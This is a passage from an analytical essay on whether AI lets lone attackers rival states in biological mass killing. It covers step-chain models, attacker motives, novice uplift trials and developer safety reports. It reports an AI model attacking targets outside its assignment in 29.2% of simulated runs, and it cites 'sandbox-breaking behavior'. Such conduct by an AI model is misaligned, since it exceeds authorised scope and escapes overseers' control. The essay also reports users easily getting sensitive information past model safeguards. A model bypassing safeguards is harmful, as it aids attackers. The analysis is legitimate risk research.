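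Rees answered that one extreme loss can wipe out many years of steady gains, as it can in financial markets, and that even one successful attack is too many if the damage spreads around the world. Pinker accepted that wars and pandemics have thick tails, so they disagreed about this particular kind of event, not about the statistics. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), they agreed that governments and terrorist groups with specific aims would hesitate to release a disease they couldn't control, and they most feared a deranged loner with expertise.

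Covid-19 began before the deadline and killed far more than a million people, but nobody could say whether it counted because its origin was uncertain. Pinker would win if the pandemic was natural, while Rees could win if it leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, since that could make it a bioerror. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favored a natural origin, but the two men agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

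Matt Ridley, a science writer who leans towards the lab-leak theory, wrote in December 2024 that Rees and Pinker would settle their bet at the end of that month, and that Rees would probably have to pay, wrongly in Ridley's view. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) explained that a scientist should keep updating on new evidence, but a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline.

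The origin of Covid-19 is still unresolved. A WHO expert group concluded in June 2025 that most of the data supported an animal origin, but it couldn't get the information it needed to judge whether a laboratory accident was the cause, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025). A March 2026 article on Science-Based Medicine argued that a natural origin was much more likely. In August 2026 Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to Covid, said he now thought a laboratory leak was the most likely explanation, according to Turley's *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (2026).

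If Covid began with a laboratory accident, the base rate would change as well as the bet. Pinker's three cases average about 24 deaths each. Adding Covid, with at least seven million deaths, would raise the average to well over a million. One disputed case would then outweigh the rest of the record, as often happens with heavy-tailed data. A laboratory origin still wouldn't support those who fear lone attackers most, because the accident would have happened at a state-run institute, and the deadliest biological attack by a private person would still be the one that killed five.

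## How many would attempt mass killing, and who would succeed

Pinker's bet depended partly on how few people both want to cause a catastrophe and are able to. Death tolls can't show how many such people there are, because they leave out people who had only the motive or only the ability to attack. Researchers have therefore studied ability and motive separately, and have made more progress on ability.

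### A chain of steps

A biological attacker has to finish several tasks in order, and failing at any of them ends the attempt. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled this sequence to compare biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the sequence as running from a malicious or misguided intention to an idea, then to biological data, a living organism, testing and release.

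In the model, an actor has to pass N steps, each independent of the others. The chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, close to one for the strongest, and steep in between. Power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. A simple way to write these assumptions, which may differ in detail from the paper's own equations, is

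**number of actors with power x or more ∝ x^−(α − 1)**

**chance of passing one step: s(x) = x^k / (x^k + d^k)**

**chance of passing all N steps = s(x)^N**

Here *d* is the power at which an actor has an even chance of completing a step, and *k* sets how steeply that chance rises with power. For actors with power far below *d*, a tenfold rise in power multiplies the chance of completing each step by about 10^k, and so the chance of completing all *N* steps by about 10^(kN). Actors with ten times the power are also 10^(α − 1) times rarer. Suppose they are 100 times rarer and twice as likely to complete each step. Their higher chance of finishing then outweighs their rarity only if there are seven or more steps, since they are 64 times as likely to finish six steps and 128 times as likely to finish seven.

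Sandberg and Nelson found that if a biological event occurs, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as an attack requires fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. This finding doesn't show how likely an event is.

### One state against 100,000 amateurs

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, illustrates why the length of the chain matters so much. Suppose one state has a 90% chance of passing each step, 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance, and everyone tries once.

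| Steps | Expected successes by the state | Expected successes by the weak actors | State's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 10 | 6% |

Removing a step raises the state's expected successes by only a ninth, because the state rarely failed at that step, but it multiplies those of the weak actors by ten. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model used in biology, interprets Sandberg and Nelson's result to mean that a tool that makes several steps easier can shorten the chain in effect, without removing any step. If a tool raised a weak actor's chance from 10 percent to about 32 percent at two of the steps, that would have the same effect as removing one. If it doubled the chance at all six, the weak actors would have 64 times as many expected successes.

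The number of steps depends partly on how an analyst describes the work. Someone could split a step that an amateur passes one time in ten into ten smaller steps that he passes four times in five, and his overall chance would hardly change. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) gives rough, "notional" ratings to six steps. It rates forming the intention, planning and obtaining biological data as easy, release as intermediate, and creating and testing the organism as hard. Because three of the steps are easy, the six-step chain is closer to a three-step one. The paper adds that the data needed to put numbers on the steps don't exist, and that nobody should make dangerous organisms just to collect that data.

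The table also assumes that everybody tries. At four steps the weak actors lead by about 15 to one, so the state would lead again if it were certain to try and fewer than about one in 15 weak actors did. Counting the intention to attack as another step doesn't solve this problem, because the S-shaped curve would then imply that powerful actors are more likely to want to attack, and there is no reason to think that resources make anyone want to cause a plague.

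### One very hard step

Sandberg and Nelson found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. An actor can't be more likely to finish the chain than to pass its hardest step. Suppose the weak actors pass one of the four steps only one time in a million, while the state passes it half the time. Even if AI got everyone through the other three steps every time, the 100,000 weak actors together would have 0.1 expected successes, compared with 0.5 for the state.

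*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper about setting danger levels for AI models, makes the same point about advice. Even very good help with information may barely raise an attacker's overall chance of success if the physical work stays hard. But the paper warns against treating every step as a single obstacle. If an attacker can try two independent routes past a step, each with a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance of getting past it is 19 percent.

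*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), by Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, considers only designed organisms that could cause a worldwide catastrophe. Montague believes that testing such an organism is hard enough to exclude nearly everyone. The organism would have to spread by itself and be new to doctors, who would otherwise know how to respond. Its novelty would also be a problem for the designer, because how a disease spreads depends mostly on people's bodies and behavior and can't be calculated from the organism alone. The designer would need to test each version in realistic conditions, and caged animals are a poor guide to people in a city. Montague thinks this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

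He concludes that neither lone attackers nor careless scientists could produce such an organism. Governments have the resources but mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to fight. The most relevant attackers would be mid-sized organizations with many members and a strong wish to kill, such as Aum Shinrikyo. Comparing only states and loners leaves out these groups, which can matter a great deal even if no single step is very hard. In the invented example, 20 groups with a 50% chance at each of six steps would have about 0.3 expected successes, three times as many as the 100,000 weak actors.

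Montague infers the difficulty of testing from how badly scientists predict the behavior of invasive species, epidemics and other complex systems, rather than measuring it. An attacker could skip the tests, but Montague argues that an untested new organism would probably fail to spread. In the model, this attacker still faces the testing step, with very poor odds of passing it. Montague's argument is much stronger against an extinction-level attack than against one that kills a million people, because he accepts that known diseases, which evolution has already tested, can still be dangerous.

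He presents his paper as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, who in his account found that weak actors make up most of the danger. The abstract of their paper, *Who Should We Fear More*, makes a more cautious claim, that powerful actors are the more likely culprits unless the chain of steps becomes short. In both papers, one very hard step would keep weak actors out, but they differ on whether such a step exists.

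### When success at one step predicts success at the next

Sandberg and Nelson's assumption that the steps are independent probably understates the danger from weak actors. Someone with the skill to pass one laboratory step is more likely than average to pass the next. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 weak actors are more competent than anyone realizes and have a 50% chance of passing each step. The other 99,000 pass each step slightly less than 10% of the time, so the average is still 10%. With six steps, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to about 16, and the competent 1,000 account for nearly all of them.

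The probability of success at a late step should therefore be measured among people who have already passed the earlier steps, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance of completing every step, without assuming that the steps are independent. Testing random beginners on each task separately and multiplying their average scores would underestimate the danger.

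Many attempts can also fail for the same reason. If one step requires a skill that no amateur has, all 100,000 will fail, and another 100,000 amateurs would not add to the danger. But if someone then publishes a simple way around the obstacle, all the amateurs get past it at once. The danger from a large number of weak actors could therefore stay near zero for decades and then rise suddenly.

### Groups that wanted the world to end

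In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) studied who might try to wipe out humanity or cause a global collapse of civilization. They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the eight billion people alive want to exterminate humanity, because of despair, delusion or some private belief. Groups are less likely to adopt this aim, because their members usually have to share it and few ideologies support it.

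Kallenborn and Ackerman think the beliefs most likely to motivate mass killing include those of cults that expect a better world after the destruction of this one. Aum Shinrikyo's leader thought that his cult had to start the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. Some radical environmentalists want to remove humans for the sake of other species. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only people. The radical group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman also discuss a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that reducing suffering matters most, though they know of no violent group that has openly adopted it. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder" who would end all life out of kindness.

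These examples show that the wish exists, but they contain much less evidence of attempts, since publishing an appeal in a magazine is very different from plotting an attack. Aum and RISE both expected some people to survive, including themselves. An attacker who hopes for this needs a disease that will spare his friends, which makes his task harder. Someone who wants no survivors avoids that problem but will find fewer people to help him.

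Accomplices are a weakness in any plot because they can lose heart or go to the police. An AI system that did their work would remove this check on someone trying to destroy the world, much as it would remove a dictator's dependence on his secret police. Kallenborn and Ackerman still judged it extremely unlikely that terrorists would destroy humanity or civilization in the near to medium term. Such groups' ambitions have always vastly exceeded their abilities, but Kallenborn and Ackerman expect biotechnology to require less and less skill.

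Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the number of people with such wishes, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, also changes constantly, and that totalitarianism produces a significant share of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humankind, and invites aliens to invade. If he is right, restraining governments would also reduce the danger from individuals, and watching everyone to catch a few dangerous people could create more of them.

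A novel can't show that this really happens. Most of the people and groups in Kallenborn and Ackerman's account came from democracies: Aum from Japan, RISE and Kaczynski from the United States, and Pentti Linkola, an environmentalist who said he would sacrifice himself if millions would die with him, from Finland. Totalitarian states may have produced others whom the police caught early and nobody wrote about. Ćirković uses "totalitarian" for ideologies as well as regimes, so a cult like Aum might fit his theory, but a theory that covers regimes, their victims and cults in free countries is hard to test.

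### Why biological attacks are rare

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI asked biosecurity specialists with decades of laboratory experience why biological attacks hardly ever happen. Olvera writes that they are rare partly because biological weapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim an epidemic, or vaccinate his own side without revealing the plan. A bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so Olvera thinks it hasn't yet changed which weapon a violent person would choose.

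In an interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy described three obstacles to using disease as a weapon. People inherit a taboo against it. Beginners in biology also face what he calls a moat, and crossing it takes *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing. He compares it to cooking, where having the recipe doesn't mean you can bake a soufflé.

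Working scientists tend to agree that the danger is small. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study, drew on participants from more than 30 academic institutes. Most rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats, and some pointed out that the tools had been available for years. One participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and another had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk. Scientists may trust their colleagues too much, but they also see more laboratories than anyone else.

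Snyder-Beattie, in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, instead attributes the lack of major attacks so far mostly to technical limits. Olvera's explanation about bad weapons fits people with political aims, who need to control a weapon's effects. It doesn't cover someone who wants everyone to die, because he wants a weapon that spreads out of control. Practitioners' reasoning can explain why the Irish Republican Army used bombs, but it offers little reassurance about a future group like Aum Shinrikyo.

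### Capable people and missing attacks

One way to separate the two explanations is to count the people who already have the means. If thousands of trained biologists could carry out an attack and none does, lack of motive must be a large part of the reason. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genetic material of viruses. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organization, began with about 100,000 university biologists and doctoral students and, after accounting for skills and equipment, arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. He thought that including private companies could make the number 1.5 to 3 times as large. Montague began with 400,000 to 700,000 people, applied stricter criteria, and arrived at 40 to 70.

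They disagreed mainly about how hard one part of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. Ivins's case is relevant to the second question, because investigators examined his late hours only after people had died.

The two counts lead to very different conclusions about how safe trained biologists are. If something hasn't happened in *n* opportunities, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, since an event with that rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of never occurring. Sharkey's 10,000 capable people make 200,000 person-years over the past 20 years, so with no known attack, the rate is probably below one in 67,000 per person per year. Montague's 50 make only 1,000 person-years, which raises the limit to about one in 330. On Sharkey's figures, the lack of attacks suggests that trained biologists are very safe, but on Montague's it is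 almost no evidence, because hardly anyone has been able to carry one out.

Both calculations assume that the number of capable people stayed the same for 20 years, although it was probably lower at first. They also leave out attempts that failed unnoticed. Most importantly, they cover people who completed long scientific training, a filter that Amodei fears AI would let newcomers avoid. The biologists' record may be a poor guide to what they would do.

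### Would an easier attack attract new attackers?

Making an attack easier could also increase how many people try. The formula for expected deaths treats the chance of trying and the chance of succeeding as separate factors, but people are more likely to attempt something they think will work. Suppose 1,000 people want mass death badly enough to work towards it for a year, and 100,000 badly enough to work for a week. If a tool cuts the work from a year to a week, the number of attackers grows a hundredfold, although nobody's wishes have changed.

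Some of these newcomers would be the people Kaufman fears, who see no point in a smaller attack. Such a man might live an ordinary life for decades and do nothing illegal until he believed he could succeed. Police who look for dangerous people among those with a violent past would miss him.

But the people an easier attack attracts are also the least determined, so they are the most likely to give up when something goes wrong. If the 100,000 newcomers are each a tenth as likely as the original 1,000 to pass each of two remaining hard steps, they will produce no more successes than the original group. Their numbers matter most if every hard step becomes easy at about the same time. An AI system that only gave advice would probably leave people some of the discouraging work, while one that could also run the laboratory might not.

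### Estimating a motive that almost nobody has

No survey could directly measure how many people want to kill everyone. If one person in a million truly wanted to, and one in a thousand said so as a joke, about 999 of every 1,000 people who said it would be joking. Interviews with convicted attackers don't help much either, because most people with this motive have not attacked anyone.

Some researchers avoid the question of motive by extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks. One of the models in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which the paper calls naive, uses a power law with an exponent like the one Clauset and his colleagues found for chemical and biological attacks. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then about 14 in a million. Assuming one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that such a disaster leads to extinction, the yearly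 risk of extinction is about one in 700,000. Changing the exponent by 0.2, the standard error of Clauset's estimate, would make the result about 90 times larger or smaller. The calculation also puts cults that poison salad bars on the same curve as people who want to kill everyone, which ignores the difference in their aims.

Even a very rare motive could lead private attackers to kill as many people as governments do. Suppose that 100 million people become able to attack, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that each success kills ten million people. Private attackers would then match Goldhagen's conservative average of 830,000 deaths a year if one capable person in 120 million made an attempt each year. Even on Sharkey's generous count, the record of trained biologists shows only that the annual rate is probably below one in 67,000, a limit about 1,800 times higher than one in 120 million.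 To show that the rate is below one in 120 million, 10,000 capable people would have to go 36,000 years without a single attempt.

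## Whether AI has lowered the barriers to mass harm

Private attackers can rival governments only if many more people become able to kill on a large scale. Whether AI is making that happen depends on whom it helps. A model that teaches a beginner passable laboratory skills adds to the danger from individuals, while one that saves a team of virologists three weeks of work adds more to the danger from states and well-funded groups. Most studies have looked at only one kind of user, and none has tested anyone on a real weapon.

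### Why rich programs got so little

The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of people working on biological weapons, and Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and university-trained scientists, but neither got the weapons it wanted. A New Scientist reviewer, quoted in Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published*, wrote that failure was the key feature of the main programs, including the American and South African ones. The review was of a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs at George Mason University.

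Analysts used to assume that the crucial stage came early, when a program acquires what it needs to start, according to Adalja's *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015). Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the harder part comes later. Much of what a good laboratory worker knows is tacit, so it is lost when that worker leaves, and two teams can follow the same written method and get different results. Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* concluded that success depends on how a program organizes its work, manages its staff and treats the people in it. Secrecy makes all of this harder because it keeps people from sharing what they know.

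*Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that the Soviet program had plenty of scientists but failed to connect its parts. According to Better Read's listing of the book, the chapter on the Soviet program is titled "Failed Integration", and the one on small programs refers to "the Constraints of Covertness". Aum had both problems, poor integration and the need for secrecy. A review on Eukaryote Writes Blog (2017) notes that the book's advice to reward people for sharing what they learn, mix specialties, and keep the phases of a project in one place would also suit ordinary scientists.

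If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, better technical advice removes only one of several obstacles. A chatbot can't make rival institutes cooperate or keep a nervous cult member from talking. But part of her argument also helps those who worry about what individuals could do. Knowledge fails to spread inside a secret program because each member holds only a piece of it. Someone who got all the expertise he needed from one AI system would have no colleagues to hide it from. He would still need to learn the work hands-on, and the two sides disagree most about this step. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge before capable AI models existed.

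These programs also failed to meet their own goals. The Soviet goal was a weapon for fighting a world war. A program can fall far short of that and still be deadly, as the accidental leak from the Soviet program showed.

### Examining models on virology

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known test of whether AI models have practical laboratory knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing engineered pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety published it with the help of 57 expert virologists. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions, mostly about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which scientists usually learn by working in a lab. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, several models did better than most of the experts, even though the experts answered questions in their own fields.

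AI developers now use the test routinely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) used a version with 279 questions and covers the 107 that don't require looking at an image. Human experts got 21.1 percent of these right, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models. Beam's developers caution that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

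A model that passes an exam doesn't necessarily help a person who couldn't pass it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much models helped beginners with biology tasks done at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests the experts had taken. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, so the beginners weren't getting as much from the models as they could. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

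This is strong evidence that AI gives novices knowledge that used to take years of study. It doesn't settle whether AI has lowered the barriers to mass harm, because lack of knowledge wasn't the main thing stopping them.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on whether that knowledge is enough. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that doesn't cause disease in people. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff taught everyone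 safety and the basics of using AI models, but no laboratory technique.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core-task result that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |

The researchers chose the result in the first row in advance as the trial's main measure. The count was four people against five, so it shows no benefit from the models. The models may have helped people grow cells, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

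Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial. They estimated that models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have made people a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without them.

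So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected it only 36 percent of the time. The trial also made the job easier than a real attacker's, since participants got a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything or hide. But they couldn't work on the problem in the evenings, and some made little use of the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits Revill and Jefferson's point that people can now learn some hands-on skills from a screen.

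### Bad hands or bad advice?

The trial at first seemed to confirm that beginners fail because they lack practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task that began with a planning step, choosing the right components from a list, which takes no manual skill.

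Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The notebooks showed that 27 of the others used the wrong components and four used the wrong method. The original study counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several components, only some of which were right. Because only 12 people finished the task, that count made it look as if lack of skill had stopped the other 44. The 12 who finished were 41 percent of the people with a workable plan, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

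The models had often given wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a new trial might find more uplift. That is plausible, but the 41 percent figure may overstate the models' potential. The people who chose correctly were probably more able than the others, who might have failed at the bench even with perfect advice. SecureBio also helped create the virology test, so it has some stake in showing that high scores matter.

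Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence about beginners in a laboratory comes from models more than a year old. The evidence about current models comes from tests on a computer.

### What the skeptics conclude

Skeptics have good reasons for trusting laboratory evidence more than computer tests. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on teaching from mentors, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which reading cannot supply. Professional scientists' experience with AI seems to fit this argument. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab.

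AI agents may also be poor at judging which experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next, and marked each agent's choice against criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Someone trying to make something new needs this judgment far more than someone copying a known method, so the result supports Montague's view that designing a new disease would be much harder than recreating an old one.

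These arguments have limits. Reilly and his coauthors also found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the knowledge they needed, and developers may learn to draw it out. Their start-up also sells work on this problem. In the trial, more than half of the participants with only the internet managed to grow cells, which also counts against the skeptics. This was supposed to be hard for beginners because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. If experts can misjudge which skills are hard to learn alone, they may be overestimating other obstacles, though the same experts were far too optimistic about the later tasks.

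If AI helps little with lab work in biology, as skeptics argue, it also helps little in a state program with thousands of lab workers. Skeptics should therefore expect the balance between governments and individuals to stay roughly where it is.

### From test results to deaths

In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti tried to work out what it would mean if a trial did find large gains for beginners. His model covers only lone attackers and very small groups. It multiplies the number of people of each type by the share who could make the virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic. The model applies Righetti's best guesses to a version of the chain of steps that Sandberg and Nelson studied.

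Righetti then supposed that AI enabled an extra ten percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helped attackers plan. The number of people able to do it and get away with it would rise elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, because he thinks most of the newcomers would be less inclined to try. He puts the yearly chance that a biologist with a doctorate and laboratory training would try at 0.3 in a million, and the chance for a science graduate with AI at 0.06 in a million. The evidence for these numbers is thin because such a rare motive is hard to measure, and Righetti's higher estimate for doctorate holders conflicts with Amodei's idea that education goes with good character.

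In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance if AI reaches certain abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% |
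| Eleven reviewers of his model (median) | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (median) | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

An annual risk of 1.5 percent means about a 14 percent chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade, compared with 3 percent at the baseline. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and checks on synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk most of the way back down.

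The experts had to imagine, among other abilities, an AI model matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most didn't expect AI to surpass humans on that test until after 2030, but it had already done so, according to a TIME story republished by Wish Pittsburgh. Taken literally, their answers mean that part of the extra risk has already arrived. But they could have overestimated how much the test matters, since someone who thinks such a model is years away may picture it as more useful to an attacker than the real one turned out to be.

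The 2025 trial also doesn't settle whether Righetti's threshold of ten percentage points has been reached. Its best estimate is that models gave no gain. But at the top of its margin of error, about 17 percent of people with models would have finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a gain of just over ten points. Those tasks were easier than the work Righetti had in mind.

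In Righetti's model, lone attackers cause an estimated 2,000 deaths a year at the baseline and 14,000 with capable AI. The higher figure is about a sixtieth of Goldhagen's conservative average of 830,000 deaths a year caused by governments. If AI also helped attackers discover new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate rises to 50,000, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000. On these figures, governments would most likely remain far deadlier than private attackers, who would overtake them only near the top of the range. Someone who fears individuals most can still point out that much of the danger comes from a few very bad outcomes.

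### What the developers report

OpenAI warned in 2025, in a passage Righetti quotes, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Companies have since focused more on skilled users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for helping people develop novel chemical or biological weapons.

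Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. For its assessment, teams of experts spent up to 16 hours using the model on demanding projects, one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare earths. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no team has scored above 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of its plan, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

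These are large time savings for people who already had expertise. The projects ended with a plan, and the graders' low marks suggest the plans would have run into problems in the lab. Zvi agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic doesn't explain how high a score would have changed it. According to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic also revised the threshold, so verdicts from before and after the change may not be comparable.

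The statement about Mythos 5 supports the view of people who fear governments, because "well-resourced" describes states and large organizations, and because it undermines the common view that a model adds little to a program that already employs experts. But "well-resourced" also describes a rich cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, and the statement doesn't mean that beginners gain nothing. It also applies only to the model "without safeguards." Most customers get Claude Fable, a version of the same underlying model that blocks most biology research tasks, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The attackers best placed to get a model with no safeguards at all are insiders at the company and governments that can steal it or train their own.

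Anthropic's September report on misuse points in the same direction. The company had been confident that its 2025 models were far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at beginners. It "cannot make that same assurance" about its current models, according to passages quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity by users linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had military uses.

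According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, Anthropic suspected government or military ties, or deliberate concealment, in each of the report's five biology cases, though the scientists may have meant no harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited because its filters had kept the researcher on weaker models. The cases are also a biased sample, because Anthropic sees only its own users and finds only those it looks for. A state laboratory's months-long project is easier to notice than a student's occasional questions.

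Forecasts based on safeguards depend on companies keeping them on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological filters were missing from its contractors' exchanges with Claude for 11 months. A contractor is less worrying than an anonymous customer, but Ivins also had authorized access.

### Hacking as a comparison

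AI has lowered the barriers to hacking more clearly than those to biology, probably because hacking takes place entirely on a computer. In 2025 a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling ransomware written with AI, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). Ransomware locks victims' files until they pay. A year later, Anthropic claimed that lone individuals could create threats that would not have been possible a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for hacking, Anthropic concluded that the ability to coordinate AI systems through a whole operation, rather than technical skill, now separates dangerous users from the rest.

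States have gained too. Besides the Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an espionage campaign, Anthropic broke up a suspected Russia-linked campaign against Ukraine, according to *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026). The criminal gained an ability he had lacked, while the spies probably got more work done with the same staff. An amateur's gain looks more dramatic, but a skilled agency starts from a much higher level and may still do more damage.

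The models are improving quickly. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI limits access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so for now this result concerns a company's staff and partners more than the public.

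In hacking, where knowledge is the main barrier, AI made amateurs more capable within a year or two. The same might happen in biology if AI could take over the physical work, for instance through automated laboratories. But hacking has killed very few people, so these gains haven't brought private attackers closer to the death tolls of governments.

### How long restrictions hold

Filters and restricted access work only until someone releases an equally capable *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't cut off their access. In September 2026, Xiaomi claimed that its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, SiliconANGLE reported. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58.

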